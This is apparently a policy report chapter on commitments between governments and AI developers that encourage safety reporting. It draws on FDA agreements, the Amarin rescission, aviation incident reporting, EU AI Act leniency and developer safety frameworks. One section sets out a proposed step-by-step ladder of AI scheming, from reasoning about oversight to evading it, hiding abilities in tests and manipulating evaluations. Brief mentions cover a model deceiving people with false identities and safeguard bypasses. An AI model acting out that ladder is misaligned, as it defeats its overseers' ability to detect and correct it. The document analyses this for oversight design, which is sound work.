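The antitrust exemption in the defence bill would be Congress's promise to companies, before they share a finding, that sharing it does not break competition law. Governments could make similar promises about a developer's own findings, and developers could promise officials that they will respond in a certain way if a test goes badly. Since June 2026, developers have had good reason to want such promises in writing.

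### Five kinds of promise

At the weakest end, the American institute could accept the substation report and promise nothing. It could also give non-binding advice, for example that a certain safeguard looks adequate. Knowing what officials currently think would help the developer plan, but the officials could later change their minds.

A use limitation is a rule that shared information may serve only stated purposes. The institute might agree to use the report for research and for warning power companies, but not as grounds for enforcement. This is harder to arrange where one body handles both testing and enforcement, as the EU AI Office does. Pistillo and Stix suggest a firewall around the part of the office that acts as a testing institute, an idea they take from EU financial law. That law lets staff of the European securities regulator pass on confidential information only in a summary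 or aggregate form that identifies no company. A firewall would reassure developers, but they would find it hard to check whether it was working. An enforcement official who hears a rumour about a model could also formally request the same facts from the developer.

A safe harbour is a promise of a reduced penalty, or none, for those who report under stated conditions. Under the EU's money-laundering rules, a bank that reports a suspicion in good faith is not liable for the disclosure. In cartel cases, the first company to give the European Commission enough evidence for an investigation pays no fine. Pistillo and Stix offer both as templates for AI. The money-laundering rule fits better because it protects the act of reporting. Cartel immunity waives the penalty for an offence, and most findings of dangerous capabilities don't involve one.

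Most ambitiously, governments and developers can agree in advance how to respond to each level of finding. If a model scores moderately on hacking tests, officials might get two more weeks of testing. If it scores high, the developer might have to hold it back until its safeguards pass a test.

| Promise | Whom it binds | Who could enforce it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Nobody | Nobody | Either side may misread the other's silence |
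| Non-binding advice | Nobody in law, though officials risk their credibility | Nobody | Officials change their minds or learn something new |
| Use limitation | The body that receives the finding | A court, if a statute or contract contains the limit | Another agency gets the same facts by a different route |
| Safe harbour | The authority that could impose the penalty | The company, as a defence | The company misses a condition, or a different authority brings the case |
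| Agreed response | Both sides | A court, if a statute backs the agreement | New evidence triggers an exception, or a later government withdraws |

The promises are ordered by how much each one settles. Their legal form also matters, because a use limitation in a statute would protect a developer better than a detailed response that one official agreed to by telephone.

### Advice that the FDA can change

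The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of experience with such promises. It gives companies advice that it can depart from, and it also makes agreements with them that it usually has to keep.

FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) describes the pre-submission, which lets makers of medical devices get advice from the agency. The company sends specific questions, for example about how it plans to test a device's cybersecurity. The FDA answers in writing and then holds a meeting if the company wants one. According to a summary of an earlier edition of the rules by RegDesk, a regulatory software company, the FDA aims to send written feedback within 70 days of receiving the request and to hold any meeting within 75 days.

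The FDA's process for advising companies before they apply is voluntary and commits neither side. A company can ignore the advice, although it should explain why in its application. The FDA does not guarantee a favourable decision, because it may raise new questions once it sees the whole application or learns something new. It also does not review the company's data in advance. Companies still have a reason to ask for advice, since the FDA has found that its feedback helps most before testing begins, when the plan is easy to change.

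The FDA also offers an "informational meeting", which more closely resembles a developer's briefing to a testing institute. The company describes its work without expecting feedback, and officials mostly listen, though they may ask questions. The FDA recommends these meetings for devices that differ greatly from anything on the market. AI institutes could easily adopt the same label, and both sides would then know that officials' silence signaled neither approval nor objection. That might have prevented some of the confusion over Claude Fable 5, where accounts differ on whether officials approved the release or merely did not object to it.

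### An agreement that binds the FDA

Drug companies can ask for something firmer. In a special protocol assessment, the FDA and a company agree on the design and size of a trial before it starts. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) sets out the procedure:

1. The company normally meets the FDA to discuss the trial.
2. It submits one complete protocol, with specific questions, before enrolling any patients.
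3. The FDA replies within 45 days, or later if it needs outside advice.
4. If the two sides agree, the FDA puts the agreement in writing. If they don't, the company can revise the protocol, ask for another meeting or run the trial anyway.

The agreement covers the most important features of the trial, such as who can enter, the dose, the planned analysis and the endpoint (the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked). It does not guarantee approval, because the FDA still judges the drug on the results and the rest of the application.

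Once the trial has begun, federal law lets the FDA change the agreement only if the company consents in writing or the director of the reviewing division has since identified "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug." Such issues include new data that cast doubt on the endpoint, safety concerns about similar drugs, and a shift in how doctors understand the disease. The FDA can also rescind an agreement if the company's request contained false statements or left out relevant facts, and a company that departs from the agreed protocol loses its protection.

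Before rescinding an agreement, the director must give the company written reasons and offer a meeting. The company gets another chance to meet afterwards and can then appeal within the FDA. In principle it could also sue, but American judges tend to defer to the agency on scientific questions. The FDA also tries to identify other agreements affected by the same issue and warn those companies. If officials asked a developer to delay a model, the developer would want the same assurance that they were looking at its competitors too.

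The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. This record is impressive, but it probably makes the promise look slightly stronger than it is. Many drug trials fail, and when a drug plainly doesn't work, the FDA has no need to rescind the agreement.

### How Amarin lost its agreement

The best-known rescission involved Amarin, the maker of the purified fish-oil drug Vascepa. In July 2012 the FDA approved Vascepa for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. FDA official Curtis Rosebraugh explained in a court declaration that the main reason to treat these patients is to prevent pancreatitis. Amarin also wanted to sell the drug to a much larger group, people on statins whose triglycerides were high but below 500 mg/dL. The hoped-for benefit for this group was fewer heart attacks and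 strokes.

Amarin tested Vascepa on this group in the ANCHOR trial, under a special protocol agreement with the FDA. The endpoint was a change in triglycerides, and in 2011 Amarin announced that the drug had met it. But after that agreement, several large trials of other drugs that alter blood fats reported results, according to Camargo's *Examining the Amarin VASCEPA Saga* (2015). A company statement carried by BiopharmaWatch names three that the FDA relied on: ACCORD-Lipid, AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE. In the FDA's view, they did not support the idea that lowering triglycerides in patients on statins significantly reduces their risk of heart disease.

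The FDA took the question to its outside advisers, who voted 9 to 2 against the wider approval (FDA Law Blog, *A Victory for Amarin Further Erodes FDA Regulation of Off-label Promotion*). It then rescinded the agreement. Amarin's shares fell 15% in early after-hours trading on the news (BioCentury, *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient*, 2013). Amarin appealed within the FDA in January 2014 and lost, then lost again at the next level (BioCentury, *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update*). In April 2015, the FDA refused the application (Arnold & Porter, 2015). It wanted evidence from a longer trial that counted heart attacks and strokes directly. That trial found a benefit, and in December 2019 the FDA approved Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk.

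Amarin had run the trial it agreed to and got the result it had promised, yet the agreement did not protect it when it most needed protection. But keeping the agreement would have meant approving a drug for a large group of patients based on a measurement the FDA no longer trusted. An agency responsible for safety can hardly promise to ignore new evidence, but it can promise to define narrowly what counts as new evidence, and the FDA's critics had a reasonable complaint on this point. The biotechnology trade association BIO (2016) called a fuller description of "substantial scientific issue" crucial for companies deciding whether to seek an agreement. The FDA's 2018 guidance lists examples but still leaves each decision to the circumstances. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* notes that the agency can rescind an agreement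 even when a company ran its trial as planned and met every objective.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

The agreement about tests is the easiest part to copy. A developer and an institute could settle beforehand, without new legal powers, which tasks a model will face, how hard the testers will try to draw out its abilities, and what score would worry them. They would then have less to argue about when the results arrived.

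Agreeing on the response is harder because the American testing institute does not control it. The FDA division that approves a trial design later reviews the drug, so its promise covers the decision the company cares about. The institute, however, has no say over export controls, which another part of the Commerce Department handles, and it cannot bind the White House. Its promise about restrictions would be worth little unless the agencies that can impose them also signed, or Congress put the promise into law as it did for drug trials.

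Knowledge about AI models also changes faster than knowledge about drugs. A drug trial may last years, while Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards within days of its launch. In both the Amarin and Fable cases, the troubling evidence came from outside the company that had dealt with the officials. An exception for new evidence would therefore apply often, perhaps often enough to make the agreement meaningless.

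A fixed procedure would still help. When the FDA withdrew its agreement on Amarin's ANCHOR trial, it had to give the company its reasons in writing and hear its response. Anthropic says officials gave it 90 minutes to take its models down, then sent a letter without specific details. In a real emergency, officials can't wait for weeks of meetings, but they could act first and be required to give the company written reasons and a hearing within a few days.

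The FDA has another tool that may suit AI better than the trial agreement does. A device maker can submit a plan for changes it expects to make to its product. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make those changes within the plan's limits without a new application. Similarly, officials could agree that a developer whose model exceeds a certain threshold for hacking ability may release it after adding specified safeguards. The developer would then know, before running the test, what it would have to do if it reported a result above the threshold.

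### What developers promise to tell governments

Developers' own promises are mostly in their safety frameworks, and the clauses on telling governments are weak. Google DeepMind was still considering such a clause in 2024 and has since adopted one. In the September 2025 version of its framework, the company wrote that it would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety, and only where sharing would help the development of safe AI. Because the company promises only to "aim to" share, it could fail to do so without breaking its promise. Google also decides whether each condition applies. If it believed that its safeguards had dealt with the risk, the clause would not apply, even though officials might want to check that judgement.

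OpenAI's April 2025 framework provided for publishing test results and bringing in outside evaluators, but did not commit the company to notifying a government when a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI still briefed officials before it launched GPT-5.6, so the lack of a written promise does not reliably predict what a company will do.

Anthropic had the firmest wording. Until February 2026, its policy kept a 2024 commitment to notify the US government if a model needed more than the second level of safeguards. That commitment had a definite trigger but no deadline. Anthropic's more detailed promises to the government are now those it announced on 30 June 2026, including early access for officials and notice of significant jailbreaks. They cover more, but the trigger for early access is less definite because someone has to decide whether a model "materially" advances capabilities relevant to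 national security.

Frameworks also contain promises about how the company will respond to a bad result, which matter to officials deciding whether they need to act themselves. METR, a research organisation that helped originate such policies, compared those of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. OpenAI, for example, promised not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and to apply safeguards even during development if a model became "Critical".

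The company usually chooses who decides what is sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. The researchers concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its commitments.

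These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for such a young industry. But vagueness seriously weakens a promise, whatever the company intends. California's penalties may make frameworks vaguer, because a developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to write one that is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

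### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a developer withdrawing a promise. In 2023 the company pledged to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. It removed that pledge in a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy relies instead on published safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about the company's models.

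Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on and set the pace. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023. The pledge had since become harder to keep. In 2023 Anthropic had no model near the thresholds that would have required a pause. By 2026 its models were far more capable, and it could have lost its place among the leading companies by stopping. Promises to notify officials are easy to keep and may well last, but a promise to stop becomes hard to keep when it falls due, which is also when officials would most like to rely on it.

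Nobody outside Anthropic could have held it to its pledge to pause. California law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. A government that had planned around a pause would therefore have had no remedy. Stelling and colleagues had already found in 2025 that some companies weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification.

Anthropic's reasoning suggests that a company that won't stop alone might agree to stop if its competitors did. A government could get a more dependable promise by collecting matching ones from several developers and bringing them into force only once all had signed. Because agreeing on delays carries antitrust risk, the companies would probably want Congress to authorise this first.

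### The European Union's year of leniency

The European Commission has made the most explicit promise on the government side. In 2025, while companies were deciding whether to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the Commission announced that for a year from 2 August, its AI Office would not regard signatories as having broken their commitments merely because they had not yet implemented all of them. The office would assume good faith and help them comply in full.

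This was a precise assurance from the responsible authority to a defined group of companies, so an EU court might protect it more readily than most official statements. The Commission gave up little by offering it, because the AI Act did not let it fine providers of these models until 2 August 2026 anyway. The assurance mainly helped companies by letting them admit that a risk assessment was unfinished without the AI Office treating the admission as a breach. Neither the companies nor the Commission has published enough to show whether any company did so.

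The Commission does not appear to have said that it would disregard what it had learned during the year once the year ended. It offered a temporary safe harbour with no use limitation. A company that described a weakness in spring 2026 and still had not fixed it by autumn would have given the AI Office a good place to start looking. A cautious lawyer would therefore have advised the company to disclose only problems that it could fix by August.

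Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced any fines by early December. Companies may be complying, or four months may be too short for an investigation. Signing the code still has some value, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

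The AI Act also lets the Commission and a provider make firmer commitments to each other. If the Commission suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can open a structured dialogue with the provider before ordering any measures. If the provider offers to take steps to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The provider then has a formal decision that it could defend in court. But this process starts only after the Commission suspects a serious risk, so it does little for a developer that is still deciding whether to share a safety finding.

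### Reporting the steps before a dangerous capability

To make the decision to report easier, Pistillo and Stix propose that developers and government institutes prepare for it in advance. The two sides would agree on the precursors, or simpler skills, that each dangerous capability depends on and arrange them in zones. These zones would range from harmless to the "red line" that a model must not cross without adequate safeguards. The idea comes partly from nuclear engineering, where analysts map the chain of events that could lead to an accident.

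Their worked example is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the model's developers did not intend. Simplified a little, a model approaches it in these steps:

1. It can reason about itself and achieve goals.
2. It can reason that others are able to affect it and that oversight may apply to it.
3. It can work out exactly which oversight measures it faces, see that its goals differ from other people's, and consider pursuing them covertly.
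4. It can reason that it is less likely to succeed if anyone discovers its goals, and that it needs to evade or disable oversight.
5. It can act covertly, hide its abilities in tests and pretend to share its developers' goals.
6. It can do all this under strong oversight, and finally manipulate evaluations without anyone noticing.

Developers would report each step when they first detected it, before deployment. Existing frameworks name some early warnings. Anthropic, for instance, once listed the abilities to accumulate resources and exploit software flaws as checkpoints on the way to a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. Pistillo and Stix want a more complete list that all developers share.

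Under their proposal, the information would get more protection in each higher zone. For the most sensitive reports, a special access programme could limit access to named people among those with clearance. Institutes would warn their foreign counterparts as models moved up the zones. To avoid revealing a company's secrets, they could use what intelligence agencies call a "tearline", a section of a secret report written so that a partner can act on it without learning the sources or methods used.

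The proposal therefore specifies how officials will protect a report, but not what they will do about it. A developer worried about restrictions would want to know both.

### Whether graded responses would lower the stakes

Suppose officials did attach a response to each zone. In the earlier example with invented numbers, reporting brought the developer a benefit of 2, and restrictions costing 10 in the next period counted as 9 today. If every report carried a 25% chance of those restrictions, each would cost 2.25 on average, and the developer would report nothing. Now let officials agree to fixed responses instead:

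| Finding | Agreed response | Cost in the next period | Cost today | Does the developer gain by reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early precursor | Extra tests during development | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Close to the red line | Stronger safeguards before release | 2 | 1.8 | Yes, barely |
| Past the red line | Release to approved users only | 10 | 9 | No |

Officials would now get two reports instead of none. They would still miss the worst finding, because making a severe response certain does not reduce the developer's loss from it. However, a developer that had reported the first two steps would have trouble concealing the next, because officials would expect it and could test for it. If a developer caught concealing the worst finding also loses 10 in the next period, it gains by reporting only when its chance of being caught is above 78%. If officials apply the same restrictions to competitors,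 so that the developer loses 4 from them instead of 10, the threshold drops to 18%.

This creates a new difficulty, a version of the ratchet effect. A developer that looks ahead will realise that its early report helps officials catch the later finding. In the example, reporting an early precursor leaves the developer better off by 1.1. A loss of 10 from a restriction two periods away is equivalent to a loss of 8.1 today, so if the early report makes that restriction more likely by about 14 percentage points or more, the developer is better off saying nothing from the start. Graded responses therefore work best where officials would probably notice the capability anyway. Elsewhere, they need limits on how officials can use early reports, or a milder response at the top of the scale.

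This assumes that the steps exist and come one at a time. Pistillo and Stix describe their list of steps toward scheming as only an illustration, and they want researchers to work out in more detail how the steps cause one another. Nobody has shown that models acquire these skills in that order. Human writing contains many examples of deception, so a model trained on it might learn to hide its abilities without first reasoning about who oversees it. The early steps may also have lost their value as warnings, because leading models could already reason about themselves and pursue goals when the proposal appeared. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra invented false identities to deceive people.

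A model may also move through several zones at once. Stelling and colleagues warn that AI capabilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably, which is one reason they want thresholds to include a safety margin. If a developer finishes a long training run and finds that its model has moved through three zones, it has to make a single alarming report, just as it would have without zones. Testing intermediate versions during training would catch some of these jumps. An agreement could also specify that officials will apply only the response for the highest zone reached, without adding the responses for the lower zones.

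Some abilities do seem to increase gradually enough to give advance warning. In AISI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol completed supply-chain attacks more often than GPT-5.5, and Astra did so more often than Sol. If officials and OpenAI had agreed beforehand to respond once a model completed attacks in 5% of runs, Sol's 6.3% would have triggered that response before Astra's release. This is one test of three models, and it measures their tendency to attack as well as their ability. Still, it suggests starting with hacking, where testers can score a model's progress through each stage of an attack. Deception is the worst place to start, because a model with more advanced deceptive abilities may be able to hide them from testers.

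## Which forum features make people readier to report

Before sharing a finding, a developer will want to know who will receive it, who else will be present and whether anyone will repeat it. Nobody appears to have measured how much these things affect AI developers' willingness to report. The best evidence comes from civil aviation, where regulators have spent more than fifty years trying to get people to report their own mistakes.

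### A recipient separate from the enforcer

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in cloud. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, United had also reported the incident more widely, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know what to do with the information.

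The FAA writes American aviation safety rules and punishes people who break them, so pilots had reason to be wary of confiding in it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, recounts that people who had reported mid-air near misses to the FAA in the late 1960s and early 1970s came to believe the agency had kept the data from them, manipulated it or left parts out. When the FAA launched a new reporting programme in April 1975, most aviation organisations opposed it. A pilots' magazine explained that people were reluctant to work with "the cops who might punish them".

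The FAA then asked NASA to run the programme. NASA already had researchers studying human error in aviation, and it had no power to punish anyone. Under their agreement, as NASA explained in a later newsletter, the FAA pays for the system and grants immunity, while NASA sets policy and handles the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. NASA's Charles Billings counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. The system soon received more than 5,000 reports a year, though its designers had expected 2,000. This was about ten times the earlier volume, according to congressional testimony that Eisenbraun cites.

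This is good evidence that a separate recipient matters, because the FAA had already offered confidentiality and freedom from punishment in 1975, and few people had accepted. But NASA's arrival was not the only change. The aviation organisations would not recommend the system to their members until the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft out of the database, and their support probably brought in many reports too.

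### Limited immunity

A pilot who reports to NASA gets less protection than the word "immunity" suggests. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
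- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA also promises not to use the report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA refers to the responsible agencies without removing the names.

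Under the original, more generous terms, the FAA waived punishment for everyone involved in an incident if anyone reported it within five days. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the waiver. He said that it had prevented 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324, so the agency was losing about a quarter of its cases. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

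John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, looked into the lost cases. In about 28% of them, the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45-day limit whether anyone had filed a report. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. ASRS managers also checked about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The waiver did cause the FAA to lose some cases, but Bond seems to have overstated its effect.

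Bond settled for a compromise, on which the current terms are based. It limited the waiver to the person who files the report and withheld it from people with an earlier violation. People still reported. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a later engineering paper, records a rise from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year. When the FAA revoked all immunity in its earlier near-miss scheme, it received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme. Pilots therefore seem to need some protection, but not as much as they had in 1976. Neither case was a controlled experiment, and growing air traffic would have increased the number of incidents anyway.

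A Danish law in force since August 2001 requires people in aviation to report safety occurrences. The authorities may use the reports only for safety analysis and cannot prosecute anyone on the basis of their own report. Under the earlier voluntary system, the press could obtain reports on request and the people who filed them could face prosecution.

According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), reports of flight occurrences rose by more than 75% over the reporting law's first two years. Danish officials received 3,617 reports in 2002, of which about 2,500 concerned flights. They did not publish a count from before the law, but these figures imply fewer than about 1,430 flight reports a year before it. About 870 of the other reports in 2002 concerned air traffic control and included a type of occurrence that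 people had not previously reported.

Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so its figures can't show how much each contributed, but they do suggest that the two are compatible. This is relevant to California and the European Union, where AI developers must file some reports but have little assurance about what will happen after they do.

### Removing names

NASA protects pilots by making sure it cannot identify them for long. The report form has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details. An analyst may use it to call the reporter with questions, as happened with about 16% of reports in 1979. NASA then sends the strip back without keeping a copy and deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. In the database, it often replaces the airport's name with "ZZZ". According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the system's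 confidentiality.

Danish officials rely on a legal penalty instead. They may know who filed a report, but anyone who breaks the non-disclosure guarantee commits an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. NASA's method is safer for the reporter because nobody can leak or demand a name that is no longer on file. It also makes reports harder to check. Bond complained that much of NASA's data was nearly a year old and unverified, while the FAA knew the sources of its own data and could go back to them.

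A NASA official told Congress that 70% of the reports in the database revealed human error, and that pilots often described mistakes they would not tell anyone else about. This suggests that anonymity made people more candid, but they also had immunity, and no study appears to have separated the effects of the two. Bond thought anonymity made immunity unnecessary. The pilots' and controllers' organisations disagreed, partly because someone else might report the same incident to the FAA.

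### Useful feedback

People are more likely to keep reporting if they can see that it does some good. In one early case, a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot landed safely and reported the clearance to NASA, which had already received a similar report. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

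During the system's first quarter, NASA sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards. It received 108 replies, and in 70 of them the recipients said that action was under way. NASA now also publishes a monthly newsletter of report extracts and a public, searchable database of reports. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. Airlines can send NASA copies of reports their staff have filed internally, so that growth is not purely a sign of trust. NASA also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so a rise in reports about one airport does not prove that it has become more dangerous.

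The US government has had much less success with Automated Indicator Sharing, which the cybersecurity agency CISA created in 2016. Companies and agencies use it to exchange machine-readable signs of cyberattacks and ways of defending against them. Many companies left even though the 2015 cyber-sharing law protected them from lawsuits and CISA needed their consent to reveal their identities to other federal agencies. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

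| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants is a better guide to companies' willingness to share than the volume of items, because a few large contributors dominated the volume. One federal participant that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing in 2022. Volume recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity platform joined and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. The number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024.

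The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. Poor feedback may also have contributed. An earlier examination, covering 2019 and 2020, found that the information participants received was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. Participation was still growing then, so the quality problem came before the decline, but it may not have caused it. When the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views in the latest review, only 10 responded. The companies interviewed found the service useful, but participants who respond are probably more satisfied than most.

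Legal protection removes one reason for staying silent but does not give anyone a reason to report. Pilots had both protection and a reason to report, since a report could save their licence and might also get a dangerous procedure changed. An AI developer that sends officials a finding and never hears back has little reason to report again, even if it is legally protected.

### Small groups, regular meetings and unattributed remarks

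A consultative forum for AI would be quite different from either system, with perhaps a dozen people who know one another. There is much less evidence about such groups, and most of it is the opinion of experienced people.

NASA credits much of the reporting system's acceptance to an advisory committee drawn from across aviation. Its members helped design the system and then urged their unions and associations to use it. NASA meets them twice a year and shows them proposed policy changes before making them. In the 1979 dispute, Bond asked the committee for its advice on ending the waiver and then disregarded it. The committee's chairman told Congress that this had "grossly breached" the faith on which the system was founded.

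*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) gives the most detailed advice about AI, drawing on studies of similar events and of unofficial diplomacy. It recommends that organisers keep confidential who said what, and suggests the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Organisers might also keep the list of participants secret, which would make it easier for some people to attend and speak freely, but outsiders might then take the dialogue less seriously. One compromise is to announce only some of the names. The paper also suggests publishing a summary afterwards, so that each side can see that the other shares its concerns.

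Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose participants who will engage constructively and follow the rules. Inviting the same people each time builds stronger relationships but fewer of them, and they think the right balance between returning and new participants depends on the case. They also want participants to understand the limits of each other's influence. Otherwise, a researcher who argues sincerely for caution may lose the others' trust when her company does the opposite.

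This advice needs adapting, because Guest and colleagues had in mind unofficial talks between technical experts, including Americans and Chinese, about AI systems that escape human control. They warn that companies may keep their staff away if they fear leaking technical insights to rivals, and suggest that organisers discourage technical specifics. A forum that followed this suggestion could not discuss a finding such as the substation flaw in useful detail. Developers could instead give findings to the institute privately and use group meetings to discuss test methods or types of safeguard that often fail.

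A rule against attribution also protects a company's staff more than the company. An engineer may speak more frankly if nobody can quote her, but the officials in the room still know which company she works for and what she said about its model.

### What carries over to AI developers

Removing names works for pilots because there are so many of them. Denmark alone had more than 6,000 licence holders in 2003. If an institute told five AI developers that one of them had an unreleased model that could break into a well-defended network, each developer without the model would have only four candidates to consider. If public test results ruled out two of those, a guess would be right half the time. Anonymity is more useful for routine problems that several companies are likely to share, such as a faulty test or a safeguard that users can bypass with a common method.

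The small number of developers also limits what officials can learn from the reports as a group. NASA looks for patterns in thousands of reports, most of them minor on their own. The American AI institute had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, and NASA now receives about that many reports in three hours. Officials therefore must investigate each AI finding individually, which requires more detail and makes it harder to hide the source.

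A finding about an AI model is also worth much more to competitors than a pilot's report of flying at the wrong altitude, which reveals nothing another airline could sell. Aviation has had similar trouble where companies control the reports. Many American airlines run their own confidential reporting programmes, with limited immunity from the FAA. NASA warns that fear of liability can distort investigations in these programmes, and that an airline may be tempted to suppress information that would embarrass it or put it at a competitive disadvantage.

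The most important difference from aviation may be that the reporter is a company. A pilot who decides whether to report is also the person whose licence is at risk, so the waiver protects the person making the decision. In an AI company, a researcher may find the problem, a lawyer may advise against putting it in writing, and an executive may care mainly about the launch date. A promise not to fine the company does very little for the researcher.

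Pilots also know that somebody else may report them. Bond told Congress that an observer or third party had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error, so a pilot who waits may lose the chance of a waiver. But few outsiders can see what an unreleased AI model does in a test, unless the developer has given a government institute access.

A forum could get closer to the aviation system by letting employees report as individuals. An engineer could tell an independent body that her company had used a weak test, and the body could remove her name before passing the concern to officials. But a company could often guess which of its few specialists had reported. The government also can't grant the kind of protection she most needs. The FAA could waive penalties because it imposed them, but hers would come from her employer.

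Of these features, a separate recipient and useful feedback seem the most likely to work for AI. Neither requires many reporters, and both address concerns that companies share with pilots. Immunity is harder to apply to AI, because a dangerous-capability finding usually isn't an offence and the developer mainly fears new restrictions.

### The American institute and the White House

NASA had no enforcement role and was a separate agency from the one that punished pilots. The American testing institute was never that independent, since it shares a department with the office behind the June export controls. It has since moved closer to the White House. That change had been under way for some time by November, when two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

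Reuters reported in October, citing a senior Commerce Department official, that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the institute. The three senior institute officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to them. Under Executive Order 14409, both men's offices have a say in which models count as covered frontier models. Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. A developer that shares a finding with the institute may therefore be sharing it with officials who have already asked developers to limit who tests their models.

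The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the institute. In a statement, it said that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". The statement doesn't address whether the institute is independent or who can read what developers give it.

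A White House official had offered a better defence in October, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to those making decisions about AI. This argument has some merit. In June, Anthropic had to deal with the White House, the Commerce Department and the NSA, and a developer might prefer officials who can give it a firm answer. Findings may also lead to action more quickly if the president's staff support the institute. But these are reasons to make the recipient more powerful, and the FAA's first programme showed that people may not confide in a recipient with power over them.

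The arrangement is worse for developers because it is informal. They have to guess who will see a finding and what those people may use it for. If the White House formally took over the institute, it could publish rules on both.

The institute also lacks the stable staff that a trusted forum needs. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. A developer that came to trust one of these directors would soon have had to build trust with another. None of this shows that companies have become less willing to share findings. OpenAI, at least, was still asking policymakers in the summer to give the institute more money and support.

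Britain's AISI is closer to NASA's position because it has no regulatory powers, but it belongs to the department that would draft any British law on advanced AI.

### Whether comfortable forums invite capture

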